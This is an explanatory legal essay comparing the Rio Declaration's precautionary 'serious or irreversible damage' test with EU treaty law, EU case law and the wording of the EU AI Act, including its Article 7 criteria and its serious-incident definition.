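# Whether frontier AI laws use the precautionary principle's "serious or irreversible damage" test

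## The Rio Declaration's test and how to recognise it in another law

The precautionary principle is a rule of environmental law and policy that allows or requires protective action against a threat before science has settled how large the threat is. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Principle 15 says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use gaps in the science as a reason to put off protecting the environment.

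About three decades later, legislators in Europe and the Americas began writing laws about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A single general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Laws often identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them, since a developer can measure that before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such models are to help cause a catastrophe, and some of the outcomes they worry about would be irreversible. That looks a lot like the situation Principle 15 describes. Have the AI laws adopted its test?

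Whether a law uses the Rio test depends on its wording, because "precautionary" also has a loose sense that covers nearly every safety rule. A speed limit is precautionary in that sense, since it makes drivers slow down before they have hit anyone, but defending it doesn't require the Rio Declaration, because nobody doubts that fast cars kill people. The Rio test is narrower and sets out how an authority should treat doubt about threats of serious or irreversible damage. A law can be very strict about AI without including such a rule.

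### The four elements of Principle 15

Principle 15 is two sentences long. Under the first, states should apply "the precautionary approach" widely, "according to their capabilities". The second contains the test, which has four elements.

It starts with a threat. Nobody has to wait for the damage to happen, or show that it has begun.

The threatened damage then has to be "serious or irreversible". This is the formula's trigger, the condition that has to hold before the rule applies. On a literal reading, either kind of damage is enough. An oil spill from which a coast recovers in fifteen years can qualify because it is serious, and the extinction of an obscure beetle can qualify because it is irreversible, even if hardly anyone would call it serious.

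The test also requires a "lack of full scientific certainty" about the threat. If scientists already know that a factory's discharge will kill the fish downstream, the state doesn't need a rule about uncertainty, because the ordinary duty to prevent known harm covers the case.

The last part of the Rio wording is the consequence, which is weaker than its reputation. Uncertainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". This rules out one reason for delay but does not pick a measure, and a state can hold back from a measure that would cost far more than it achieves without breaking the rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* also classes the Rio wording as one of the weaker versions, and lists what it leaves open, including what "serious or irreversible" means and how plausible a threat has to be.

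### Where the wording came from

The precautionary principle is older than the Rio Declaration. Preston (2017), in *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle*, traces it to the *Vorsorgeprinzip* (roughly, the principle of foresight), which had entered West German environmental law by 1976. That principle called for detecting dangers to health and the environment early and, where appropriate, acting even when the science was uncertain.

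The *World Charter for Nature* treats irreversible damage far more strictly than Rio does. It says that activities likely to cause such damage to nature "shall be avoided", with no mention of cost. A separate paragraph on uncertainty says that activities likely to pose "a significant risk to nature" "should not proceed" where their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. A state that followed the Charter would stop a project on either ground. The UN General Assembly adopted the Charter on 28 October 1982 by 111 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions.

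By 1990 drafters had combined the two ideas in one sentence and replaced the ban with a rule against using scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay. The Bergen Declaration of that year, reprinted in the Parliament of Australia's *Selected Statements of the Precautionary Principle/Approach* (1999), is close to Rio's wording. It has the same trigger and the same phrase about scientific certainty, but it says "should" where Rio says "shall" and does not require measures to be cost-effective. Article 3(3) of the UN climate convention, also from 1992, uses "should" and says more about cost. In the text that the United Nations publishes, climate policies should "ensure global benefits at the lowest possible cost". The verb and the cost condition varied across the three texts, but the words "threats of serious or irreversible damage" did not, so they are the best words to look for in a law on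 another subject.

Many precautionary texts don't use the "serious or irreversible damage" test. The 1992 convention on the North-East Atlantic requires only "reasonable grounds for concern" that a substance may bring about hazards, and the EU's founding treaties name the principle without setting a trigger for it. The most famous example is the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), a statement by 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists. They met in Racine, Wisconsin, on 23–25 January 1998, according to IATP's copy, *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement's trigger is "threats of harm to human health or the environment", which covers harm of any size, lasting or not. The consequence is also stronger than in the Rio Declaration, because precautionary measures "should be taken"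 and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof.

The philosophers Turner and Hartzell, in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, object that the Wingspread version does not settle what counts as a threat of harm or who has to pay for the precaution. The first objection seems right. Almost any new road, drug or computer program threatens some harm to somebody, so a rule triggered by any such threat leaves officials to decide which ones warrant precaution. Limiting the trigger to "serious or irreversible" damage settles at least part of that question in advance.

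### A court applies the test: Telstra v Hornsby

The Rio Declaration is not a treaty, and no court enforces it. But Australian parliaments copied its sentence into their statutes, so judges there had to work out what it meant. In March 2006 Brian Preston, Chief Judge of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, interpreted it at length in *Telstra v Hornsby*, a case about mobile phone antennas.

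*Getting connected with the precautionary principle* (Bateman and Cashmere, 2006) describes a dispute over mobile phone antennas in Cheltenham, a suburb in the north-west of Sydney with poor reception. The phone company Telstra proposed to put two panel antennas on the roof of the local recreation club. Residents feared that the electromagnetic energy would damage their health. The council refused the application, although its own officers had recommended approval, and Telstra appealed to the court, which could decide the application afresh. The objectors argued that the court should apply the precautionary principle even if the antennas met every relevant standard.

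The planning statute listed "the public interest" among the matters a council had to weigh. Preston held that this was broad enough to include the principles of ecologically sustainable development, and so the precautionary principle, which the statute did not list separately.

He then read the formula as requiring both a threat of serious or irreversible damage and scientific uncertainty about that damage. If either is missing, the principle does not apply.

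Preston's factors for judging the first condition include how far the damage would spread, how large it would be, how long it would last, how much people value what is under threat, and whether anyone could manage the effects. Public concern also counts, as does whether that concern has a rational basis. The last factor is whether anyone could reverse the effects and, if so, how long that would take and how difficult and expensive it would be. On that basis, harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would take extraordinary time, effort or money. Irreversibility is a matter of degree, and a polluted aquifer that would need two centuries to clear is close to fully irreversible.

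Courts have not agreed on how likely a "threat" has to be. A South Australian court took the word to mean likelihood or probability. The Supreme Court of Victoria required only that the risk not be "far-fetched or fanciful", so even an extremely unlikely event can count. If most experts think a catastrophe is improbable, the court's choice of reading could decide whether it counts as a threat.

The second condition would always be met if read literally, because "full" certainty about environmental damage never exists. Preston instead asked for "considerable scientific uncertainty". The principle does not apply when the harm is fairly certain, because ordinary prevention covers that case, or when the fear is pure speculation, because the uncertainty is then not "scientific". For that lower limit he borrowed the standard of "reasonable scientific plausibility" from the legal scholar Nicolas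 de Sadeleer. A purely theoretical risk can meet it if the hypothesis is methodologically rigorous and at least a minority of the scientific community supports it. A new technology with no record of accidents can therefore fall within the test.

Once both conditions hold, the burden of proof shifts to the developer. The decision-maker has to assume that the threat of serious or irreversible damage is real, and the developer has to show that it does not exist or is negligible. Preston reasoned that by the time there is proof, it may be too late, or too difficult and costly, to change course.

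The burden shifts on this question only. The decision-maker weighs the assumed damage alongside all other factors, including social and economic ones, and it does not automatically outweigh them. The precaution must also be proportionate to the seriousness and irreversibility of the threat and the degree of uncertainty, and the decision-maker must consider its cost. Preston rejected a standard of zero risk, and wrote in the slides *Principles of Ecologically Sustainable Development* that the principle "does not necessarily prohibit" a project until there is full certainty. An authority can let a project expand in monitored stages, and can refuse it if no milder measure would reduce the threat to an acceptable level. New Zealand's Supreme Court said in 2014 that likely irreversibility is one factor that can justify a prohibition. In this line of cases, irreversibility can therefore matter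 both in deciding whether the principle applies and in deciding how restrictive the precaution should be.

The Telstra case did not meet the first condition. The court accepted expert evidence that emissions from Telstra's antennas "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect", and found no threat of serious or irreversible damage. The judge upheld the appeal and granted consent subject to conditions (United Nations Environment Programme, UNEP, 2006). The most quoted Australian account of the later steps therefore comes from a case that did not require them. Other cases did require those steps. In 1993 the same court refused a licence to take or kill Giant Burrowing Frogs to make way for a link road, because too little was known about the animals, and said that better information might allow a licence later. In 2010 a tribunal in Victoria refused licences to extract groundwater,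 partly because extraction might deplete it permanently.

The legal scholar Jacqueline Peel criticised the two-step reading. She argues that the size of a threat and the uncertainty about it are too closely linked to assess one after the other, and that requiring scientific plausibility excludes the kind of unexpected harm that made people want the principle. Preston concedes the link but answers that the statute's words "if there are threats" set a condition, and that the only possible precaution against a scientifically implausible threat is a blanket ban on whatever someone alleges to be dangerous. His answer is hard to fault as a reading of the words, but it doesn't resolve Peel's worry about unforeseen harm, because a danger that no scientist has yet proposed cannot pass even a lenient plausibility test. The law firm Maddocks reports that two judges of Australia's Full Federal Court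 have since read the principle more restrictively than lawyers commonly do.

### Severity and irreversibility

Preston used one list of factors for "serious" and "irreversible" together. The philosopher David Resnik goes further and treats reversibility as part of what makes a threat serious, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his version of the principle. The distinction matters little in a dispute about frogs or groundwater. It matters more for AI because legislators often measure harm in deaths and dollars, which show how severe the harm is but not whether anyone can undo it.

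Household accidents show the difference between severe and irreversible damage. A fire that kills a member of the family is both. A burst pipe that ruins the ground floor is severe, but insurance and six months of building work can repair the damage. Losing the only copies of some holiday photos is irreversible but not severe, because most people would soon get over it. A flat car battery is neither severe nor irreversible.

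Rio's "or" covers the first three, at least on a literal reading. A rule with a severity threshold, meaning a trigger set by the size of the harm, covers the fire and perhaps the flood, but never the photos. A rule that required "serious *and* irreversible" damage would cover only the fire. All three rules could be called precautionary.

The American legal scholar Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that every loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. The family with the burst pipe, for example, cannot get those six months back. The word therefore excludes nothing unless it is qualified, for instance by the time, difficulty and expense in Preston's list. Sunstein considers two other qualifications. Irreversibility might refer to the value of keeping options open while knowledge improves, or to losses so unique that nothing could replace them. Earlier, in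 *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) had split the precautionary principle into one version for irreversible harm and another for catastrophic harm, each with its own argument. If that split is sound, a law that covers catastrophes does not necessarily cover irreversible harm. A legislator who wants to cover both has to provide for each, or have some reason to think that covering one will also cover the other.

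### Reading an AI law for the test

Where a word appears in a legal document matters about as much as the word itself. The operative articles or sections of a law create the duties, powers and penalties. A statement of reasons often precedes them, which European lawyers call the recitals and American lawyers call the findings. Courts use it to interpret unclear articles, but it imposes no duties. Parliamentary or committee staff may also write a legislative analysis to explain a bill to the members who will vote on it. This analysis can be good evidence of what those members thought they were doing, but it is not part of the law.

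A principle can have effects from any of these places. *The Precautionary Principle*, a brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, explains that a principle in a statute or treaty can direct how its other rules apply. A law that doesn't mention the principle may still bring in the test. In *Telstra*, the judge read the whole test into the words "the public interest". The judge could do so because one of the planning statute's stated objects was to encourage ecologically sustainable development, and another New South Wales statute spelled out the precautionary principle with the full Rio trigger. Without a background like that, a court would have much less reason to read the test into a general phrase.

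Four questions are enough to compare any AI law with Principle 15:

- Does the text name precaution?
- Does it name irreversibility, in that word or a near relative such as "irreparable"?
- Does it say what to do when the science is uncertain?
- What duty follows, and for whom?

The answers can differ within a single law, as they already do in the environmental texts. The North-East Atlantic convention names precaution, deals with uncertainty and imposes a duty, but its precaution clause does not mention irreversibility. The World Charter's paragraph on irreversible damage simply requires avoiding it, and mentions neither precaution nor uncertainty. In 1989 the governing council of the UN's environment programme observed that waiting for proof about marine pollution "may result in irreversible damage", and recommended a "principle of precautionary action" to all governments. Irreversibility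 is a reason for adopting that principle but not a condition for applying it, so a reader who only searched for the word would overestimate its role.

A yes to the second question can also be explicit or implied. Use is explicit if the legal text names precaution or irreversibility. It is implied if the text does not name irreversibility but its thresholds or duties mostly catch irreversible harm. A threshold counted in deaths is the clearest candidate for implied use, because death is irreversible. A threshold counted in dollars is a weaker candidate, because much of the damage measured in dollars can be repaired. Implied use is always a matter of interpretation, and it concerns only the kind of harm that triggers the law. A law could count only deaths and still let a regulator wait for certainty before acting, which Principle 15 was written to rule out.

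## EU treaty law names the precautionary principle without defining its trigger

The EU's founding treaties name the precautionary principle but don't define its trigger. An EU text on AI that mentions precaution therefore doesn't bring in Rio's "serious or irreversible damage" test by reference, so the text itself has to be searched for those words. Readers who find the principle in the treaties will probably assume that Rio's test came with it, and writing about the European courts encourages this. For example, Janssen and van Asselt, in *The Precautionary Principle in Court*, note that the principle has no single accepted definition, then quote Rio's sentence as the best-known statement of it.

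### What Article 191 contains

The precautionary principle appears in Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two founding treaties. Under the consolidated text (European Union, 2012), environmental policy "shall be based on the precautionary principle" and on the principles of preventive action, repairing environmental damage at its source and making polluters pay. The article defines none of these principles. It does not contain the words "serious" or "irreversible", and it has no rule on what to do when the science is uncertain.

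The next paragraph requires the EU to take account of the available scientific data and of "the potential benefits and costs of action or lack of action" when it prepares environmental policy. The cost-benefit requirement roughly matches Rio's call for cost-effective measures, but it applies to all environmental policy, whether or not the science is uncertain.

The Commission, the EU's executive, acknowledged in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) that the treaty does not define the principle. It compared the principle with other general notions in EU law, such as proportionality, whose meaning officials and ultimately the courts have to work out. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance, then the lower of the EU's main courts, also observed that neither the treaty nor the legislation in that case defined the principle.

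### From the environment to beef

Much of the principle's content in EU law comes from a dispute over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which vets first detected in Britain in 1986. On 20 March 1996 a scientific committee advising the British government reported ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in people under 42. The committee had no direct evidence that BSE was the cause but thought it the most likely explanation. Two days later the EU's veterinary committee concluded that the available data could not prove that BSE passed to humans. On 27 March the Commission banned Britain from exporting live cattle, beef and many products made from them to any country while it examined the situation. Britain asked the European Court of Justice to annul the ban.

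In *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998), the court let the ban stand. It held that the institutions may take protective measures where there is uncertainty about "the existence or extent of risks to human health", without waiting "until the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent". The court applied the same rule in *Case C-157/96*, a challenge referred by the English High Court.

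The trigger in that rule is a risk to human health. The authorities need not wait to find out how serious the risk is, which is nearly the reverse of the role seriousness plays in Rio. The severity condition in the case came from the directives under which the Commission had acted, which required "a serious hazard to animals or to human health".

The court noted that the human disease was fatal and had no known cure, which helped to show that the Commission had stayed within its discretion. But the court did not make irreversibility a condition for acting, and its rule would not exclude an illness from which everyone recovers.

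The judgment also applied the idea outside environmental law. The court could rely on the treaty's environment article in a case about farm exports because that article lists the protection of human health among its objectives, and other EU policies have to take environmental protection into account. The passage refers to the principle of preventive action and never uses the word "precautionary", but later courts cited it as authority for the precautionary principle.

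In April 1999 the Council, where ministers from the member states meet, urged the Commission to be "even more determined to be guided by the precautionary principle" in its proposals on consumer matters. In a later resolution, printed in Agence Europe's *Europe Daily Bulletin No. 7860*, the Council said that the principle also applies to human, animal and plant health. It suggested considering whether to consolidate the principle formally, but Article 191 still does not define it.

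### The Commission's guidelines of 2000

The Communication is the closest the EU has to a general official definition of the principle. The Commission describes it as guidance that does not change the treaty or any legislation, but the court in *Pfizer* noted that EU institutions can bind themselves by publishing such guidelines.

Under the guidelines, an authority can invoke the principle once it has identified potentially dangerous effects of a phenomenon, product or process, and scientists have evaluated the risk as completely as they can but cannot determine it with sufficient certainty. The effects must be potentially "inconsistent with the chosen level of protection" for the environment or for human, animal or plant health. The trigger therefore depends on how much protection the EU chooses. If the chosen level is high, a suspected harm that is modest and reversible may be enough.

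The guidelines discuss risks that may have "serious consequences" if nobody acts, but "irreversible" appears only where the Commission quotes other bodies. Two of those quotations are of Principle 15, so the officials knew Rio's trigger and wrote a different one. Another comes from the appeal body of the World Trade Organization, which referred in a dispute about hormones in meat to "irreversible, e.g. life-terminating, damage to human health", a usage that makes every risk of death a risk of irreversible damage.

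The scientific evaluation should cover how severe the harm would be, including "the extent of possible damage, persistency, reversibility and delayed effect". Reversibility is therefore only one of several factors for the scientists to assess, and the authority may act whether or not they find that the damage would be reversible.

The Commission comes closer to Rio's reasoning in a passage on proportionality, where it argues from irreversibility without using the word "irreversible". Some harms appear ten or twenty years after exposure, or in later generations, and the Commission says such a risk can be reduced only at the moment of exposure. It uses this argument to explain why rapid action can be proportionate, but doesn't limit the precautionary principle to harms of this kind.

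Whether to act is then a political decision, and doing nothing can be the right one. An authority that does act can fund research, warn the public, restrict a product or, in some cases, ban it. Its measures should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory, and consistent with measures already taken in similar areas. The authority also has to compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting and not acting, giving public health more weight than economic considerations. It has to review the measures as the science develops.

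Under the Commission's guidelines, a lack of scientific proof of cause and effect "should not be used to justify inaction", which is close to what Rio requires once its test is met. The guidelines are more cautious than the *Telstra* judgment about shifting the burden of proof. The Commission would decide case by case whether to place it on the producer, except where legislation already requires approval before sale, as it does for drugs and pesticides.

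### Why a purely hypothetical risk is not enough

For many years farmers added small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make the animals grow faster. Since the 1970s scientists had warned that this could breed resistance that would spread from animals to people, leaving doctors without effective drugs against some dangerous infections. On 17 December 1998 the Council banned four of these antibiotics as feed additives. Two companies sued: Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of the four, virginiamycin, and Alpharma, Europe's largest supplier of another, bacitracin zinc, according to the court's press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

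Pfizer had a good argument, because the EU's own scientific committee had reviewed Denmark's evidence against virginiamycin, found it insufficient and not advised a ban. Both sides accepted that science had not established whether the risk was real or how serious it was. The companies said the Council was pursuing "zero risk" for political reasons.

The Court of First Instance upheld both bans but required a minimum level of evidence. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), decided on the same day as Pfizer's case, it held that a preventive measure cannot rest on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The authority does not need conclusive evidence, but the data available at the time must adequately support the existence of the risk.

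The court reasoned that nobody can prove that an antibiotic in animal feed carries no risk, now or in the future. If a bare possibility were enough, an authority could ban any additive it liked, whatever the tests showed. The court also tied risk to probability. A risk assessment has to estimate how probable and how serious the adverse effects would be, and assessors can't do that for a harm that someone has merely imagined.

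This limit resembles the "reasonable scientific plausibility" that Preston required in *Telstra*, but the EU court attached more procedure to it. The authority must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow from independent and transparent experts. It may depart from their advice, as the Council did over virginiamycin, if it has carefully and impartially examined all the relevant aspects of the case, including the experts' reasoning.

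The Court of First Instance left it to the authority to decide what level of risk is "unacceptable for society". The authority may consider how severe the effects would be, including their "persistency or reversibility" and whether they might be delayed. These factors are close to the Commission's list, and reversibility is again optional. The Council did not have to meet Rio's test, though it could have made a fair case under it, since resistance is hard to get rid of once it has spread.

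### Food law and the Gowan case

EU legislation does define the principle for food. Lexis+, a legal reference service, says the principle underpins the food-safety rules in Regulation 178/2002, also known as the General Food Law. Article 7 allows provisional measures when an assessment of the available information has found possible harmful effects on health but the science remains uncertain. The measures must be proportionate, and the authorities must review them within a reasonable time. The possible harm does not have to be serious or irreversible.

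The European Court of Justice applied a similar test to pesticides in *Gowan Comércio Internacional e Serviços Lda v Ministero della Salute* (2010). Gowan made fenarimol, a fungicide for fruit and vegetables. Britain assessed it for the EU and favoured approval, and an expert working group endorsed the assessment in 2004. Later that year the Commission drafted a ten-year approval. Several member states then objected that fenarimol might disrupt hormones. A scientific committee had already found that its effects on the fertility of male rats were relevant to humans. The Commission cut the proposed approval to seven years and then to 18 months. The final version left out vines, apples, pears and the other crops that made up most of Gowan's market.

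The court upheld the restrictions. It required the authority to identify the possible harms to health and then assess the risk comprehensively, using the most reliable data and the latest research. If the results are too limited or inconclusive to establish whether the risk exists or how large it is, the authority may still restrict the product, provided that "real harm to public health" remains likely if the risk materialises. The restrictions must be objective and non-discriminatory.

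"Real harm" is a lower threshold than "serious" damage, and the court did not ask whether an effect on fertility would be permanent. It did check that the concern was more than hypothetical. The Commission could point to several studies of hormone disruption, and the OECD had not finished its guidelines for testing for it. The court did not consider irreversible harm in its proportionality review either. The reversibility of the Commission's own measure helped its case there, since Gowan could seek renewal after 18 months and approval for more crops after a full assessment.

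The *Gowan* case shows that a little doubt can be enough to trigger the precautionary principle. The official assessment had favoured the product, and part of the remaining uncertainty concerned tests that did not exist yet. In *Telstra*, expert evidence of safety ended the case at the first step, though that evidence was much stronger than in *Gowan*.

### Does the principle bind the legislature?

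In the BSE, antibiotics and fenarimol cases, the Commission or the Council used powers under existing legislation to deal with particular products. An AI law, by contrast, is itself legislation, written by the European Parliament and the Council. The EU's AI Act rests mainly on Article 114, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules so that its internal market works.

Article 114 does not mention precaution. Its third paragraph, which the Communication quotes under its old number, 95(3), requires the Commission to start from "a high level of protection" in proposals on health, safety, environmental protection and consumer protection, and to take account of any new development based on scientific facts. Parliament and the Council "will also seek to achieve" the same objective.

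The court has nevertheless tested legislation against the principle. In *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010), it examined a directive's limit on a manganese additive in fuel. In *Case C-616/17* (2019), known as *Blaise*, a French criminal court asked it whether the EU's pesticides regulation, which rests partly on the internal-market article, was valid in light of the principle. The court upheld both laws, but it would have had no reason to review them against the principle if the legislature were free to ignore it. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* (Leonelli, 2020) likewise describes the principle as an "inner limit" on the institutions' broad discretion.

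So the principle binds the legislature, at least when an internal-market law protects health or the environment, but only loosely. Judges give the legislature wide discretion over complex technical and political choices and strike down a law only if it is clearly wrong. It is less certain how they would treat a law against, for example, AI-assisted cyberattacks, where the first victims might be banks, because the judgments discussed here all concern health or the environment. Judges extended the principle from one to the other by relying on treaty articles that link the two.

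### The charge of arbitrariness

If the law does not say which harms are bad enough to justify precaution, an official who dislikes a product can cite almost any suspected harm against it. The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* makes this complaint about the Gowan judgment, objecting that the court accepted the Commission's reliance on the principle without asking whether the Commission had done its analysis properly. It argues that this leaves the Commission "far too much discretion and far too little guidance".

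The courts have responded mostly with procedural requirements. In *Alpharma*, the Court of First Instance said that the principle can never legitimise an arbitrary measure. It reasoned that procedural guarantees matter all the more because precaution lets the institutions seriously harm people's legal interests on incomplete knowledge. The main guarantee is the scientific assessment, which a judge can check the decision against. Proportionality is a further limit. In the BSE case, the court said that an authority choosing between several appropriate measures must take the least onerous, and it noted that the export ban was temporary and subject to review.

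This guards reasonably well against officials acting on a whim, but it does much less to help a company know in advance which harms count. Scientists can estimate how likely and how bad a harm is, but the authority chooses how much risk society should accept, and judges look only for manifest errors. Pfizer and Gowan both lost despite favourable expert assessments. Under Rio's trigger, judges could also have asked whether the harm was serious or irreversible, but discretion would have remained because somebody still has to decide what "serious" means.

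### The EU version beside Rio

| Element | Principle 15 | Article 191(2) | Commission guidelines and EU judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | A threat of damage to the environment | Not mentioned | A possible harm with some scientific support; pure hypothesis is not enough |
| Gravity of the damage | "Serious or irreversible" | Not mentioned | Any harm to health or the environment beyond the risk that the authority accepts; reversibility is an optional factor |
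| Uncertainty | Lack of full scientific certainty | Not mentioned | A scientific evaluation that cannot settle whether the risk exists or how large it is |
| Consequence | Uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Environmental policy "shall be based on" the principle | The authority may act, through proportionate and non-discriminatory measures that it keeps under review |

The EU version sets a lower threshold than Rio for the gravity of the damage but is more specific about the evidence required. Suppose a new food colouring may give thousands of people a rash that clears up in a week. An EU authority with a decent study could restrict the colouring, while under Rio it would first have to argue that a passing rash is serious. If the feared harm were permanent but no study supported it, the EU authority could not act. An EU text on AI that only names the precautionary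 principle therefore requires scientific evaluation and proportionate measures, but its drafters would have to add any test of irreversibility.

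## The EU AI Act uses reversibility for other purposes

The EU's AI Act mentions reversibility, but not as a reason to act before the science is settled. In Article 7, it is one of eleven criteria for deciding which uses of AI to list as high-risk. In Article 3(49), "irreversible" helps define a serious incident, which is something that has already gone wrong. The duties for the most capable models depend on what they can do and how widely people use them, and the Act defines risk by probability and severity.

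The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Regulation 2024/1689) bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that present systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. A model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Articles 7 and 3(49) concern systems, so neither is mainly about frontier models.

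### A search for the words

None of the words "precaution", "irreversible", "irreparable" or "reversible" appears in the Act's first 131 recitals, where the legislators give their reasons for the bans, the high-risk requirements and the rules on general-purpose models.

| Place in the Act | Word | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Recitals 1–131 | None of the four | None |
| Article 7(2)(i) | "Reversible" | Helps the Commission decide whether a use of AI joins the high-risk list |
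| Article 3(49)(b) | "Irreversible" | Narrows one kind of serious incident |
| Article 75a(4), added in 2026 | "Precautionary" | Lets officials seek a judge's permission for an inspection in case they need it |

To describe its method, Recital 26 uses the term "risk-based approach" rather than "precaution", with rules that match "the intensity and scope of the risks". Recital 1 refers to "a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights, which is close to the wording of Article 114. A court could still test the Act against the precautionary principle, as one did with the pesticides regulation in *Blaise*.

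A few recitals rely on irreversibility without using the word. Recital 32 gives the "limited opportunities for further checks or corrections" as one reason against police use of live facial recognition in public places. If the software picks out the wrong man in a railway station, officers may have stopped him before anyone has checked the match. Recital 56 notes that AI in schools and universities may determine the course of a person's education and career. These worries are sensible, but the police may still use live facial recognition to look for a missing person, for example, so the difficulty of correcting a mistake does not by itself determine whether the Act allows a use.

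The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744) amended the Act in July 2026. It did not change Article 7, Article 3(49), or the definitions, criteria and duties for models with systemic risk. It did add the Act's first mention of precaution, in a new article on inspections by the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces parts of the Act, but the word has nothing to do with harm from AI there. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation before officials enter a company's premises, the AI Office must apply for one. It may also apply "as a precautionary measure", meaning just in case authorisation is needed.

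The amending Regulation also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards and did not intend that use. Recital 11 refers to "potentially serious lasting psychological and other harms" to the victims. Lasting harm is again a reason for the rule but not a condition for applying it, so the ban covers a system even if all its victims recover.

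The same Regulation postponed the main high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's own list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The European Union said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. Rio does not forbid this delay, because it rules out only a lack of scientific certainty as a reason for postponing measures, and the EU gave other reasons.

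### What the deeming clause in Article 7 does

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in areas such as education, employment, public benefits, policing and border control. Article 7 lets the Commission add to the list without a new law, though Parliament or the Council can block the change. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*, a page in the non-profit's online edition of the Act, sets out two conditions for doing so. The new use must fall within an area already on the list, and it must pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

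The Commission uses the eleven criteria to help judge the second condition. They include how far the system acts on its own, how many people it could hurt, whether those people can opt out, and how large the benefits are. Criterion (i) is the extent to which the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means of correcting it. Under the same criterion, outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible".

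Lawyers call this a deeming clause because it requires officials to treat something as true whatever the facts of the case. Suppose software in a benefits office wrongly stops a woman's housing benefit on Monday, and a caseworker notices the error and pays her on Friday. In the ordinary sense, the caseworker has easily reversed the outcome. But if the mistake had an adverse impact on her fundamental rights, the Commission must treat the outcome as not easily reversible.

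The clause stops a software company from arguing that its product should stay off the list because an appeals process can correct every mistake. Criterion (k) has a similar effect because it requires the Commission to consider what redress existing EU law offers, but not to count claims for damages. Both provisions seem reasonable to me because some people cannot wait for a remedy. For example, a tenant who misses the rent during an appeal may lose the flat.

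The clause also gives criterion (i) very little effect. The Commission can add a use only if it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the clause deems harm to any of these not easily reversible. The answer under criterion (i) is therefore nearly always the same, both for the benefit payment that arrives four days late and for a patient who dies because software gave an emergency call the wrong priority. This adds some weight in favour of listing a use, but it doesn't help the Commission choose between candidates. To separate those two cases, the Commission would have to compare their severity under criterion (f), which covers the intensity of the harm and the number of people affected.

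"Not easily reversible" is also a much lower bar than "irreversible" in Preston's sense. A broken wrist is not easily reversible, but it heals.

Irreversibility alone cannot put a use of AI on the high-risk list in Annex III. Under Article 7, the Commission can add uses only in areas the annex already covers, so it could not add one that threatened permanent harm in another area, however strong the evidence. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act.

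The Commission also applies these criteria when removing uses from the list. It can remove a use that no longer poses any significant risk, provided that the removal does not lower the overall level of protection. The deeming clause probably matters more for removals than for additions, since a company that wants its product off the list cannot rely on how quickly its staff correct mistakes.

Criterion (e) comes closest to precaution of anything in Article 7, but it does not concern reversibility. It covers harm that a system has already caused and "significant concerns" about the likelihood of harm, which reports or documented allegations to the authorities can demonstrate. The Commission therefore doesn't have to wait for proven injuries. But the criterion does not specify what the Commission should do when the reports conflict or when researchers cannot say how likely the harm is, which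 is the situation governments wrote Principle 15 to address.

### "Serious and irreversible" in Article 3(49)

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is a serious incident if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
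- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The item on infrastructure is the only one in Article 3(49) that mentions irreversibility, and it requires damage to be both serious and irreversible. The Rio Declaration's "serious or irreversible" test requires only one of the two.

Suppose an AI system that runs a region's water supply has three faults. The first cuts off a city for ten days until engineers restore the flow, which is serious but not irreversible. The second permanently erases ten years of flow records from a village pumping station, which is irreversible but hardly serious. The third is both serious and irreversible, because it wrecks the treatment works so badly that the operator abandons the site. Read literally, Rio's wording would cover all three if it applied to infrastructure, while Article 3(49)(b) covers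 only the third.

The ten-day cut might still count as a serious incident under another item, for example if a hospital patient died or the loss of pressure seriously damaged property. The gap is for large disruptions that cause no serious injury or damage.

That gap could be wide, because most disruptions end. A power cut ends when the power comes back, so on a strict reading very few power cuts would be irreversible. Preston's definition would cover more, such as the loss of transformers that take two years and a lot of money to replace. Article 3 doesn't define "irreversible", so its text doesn't settle which reading is right.

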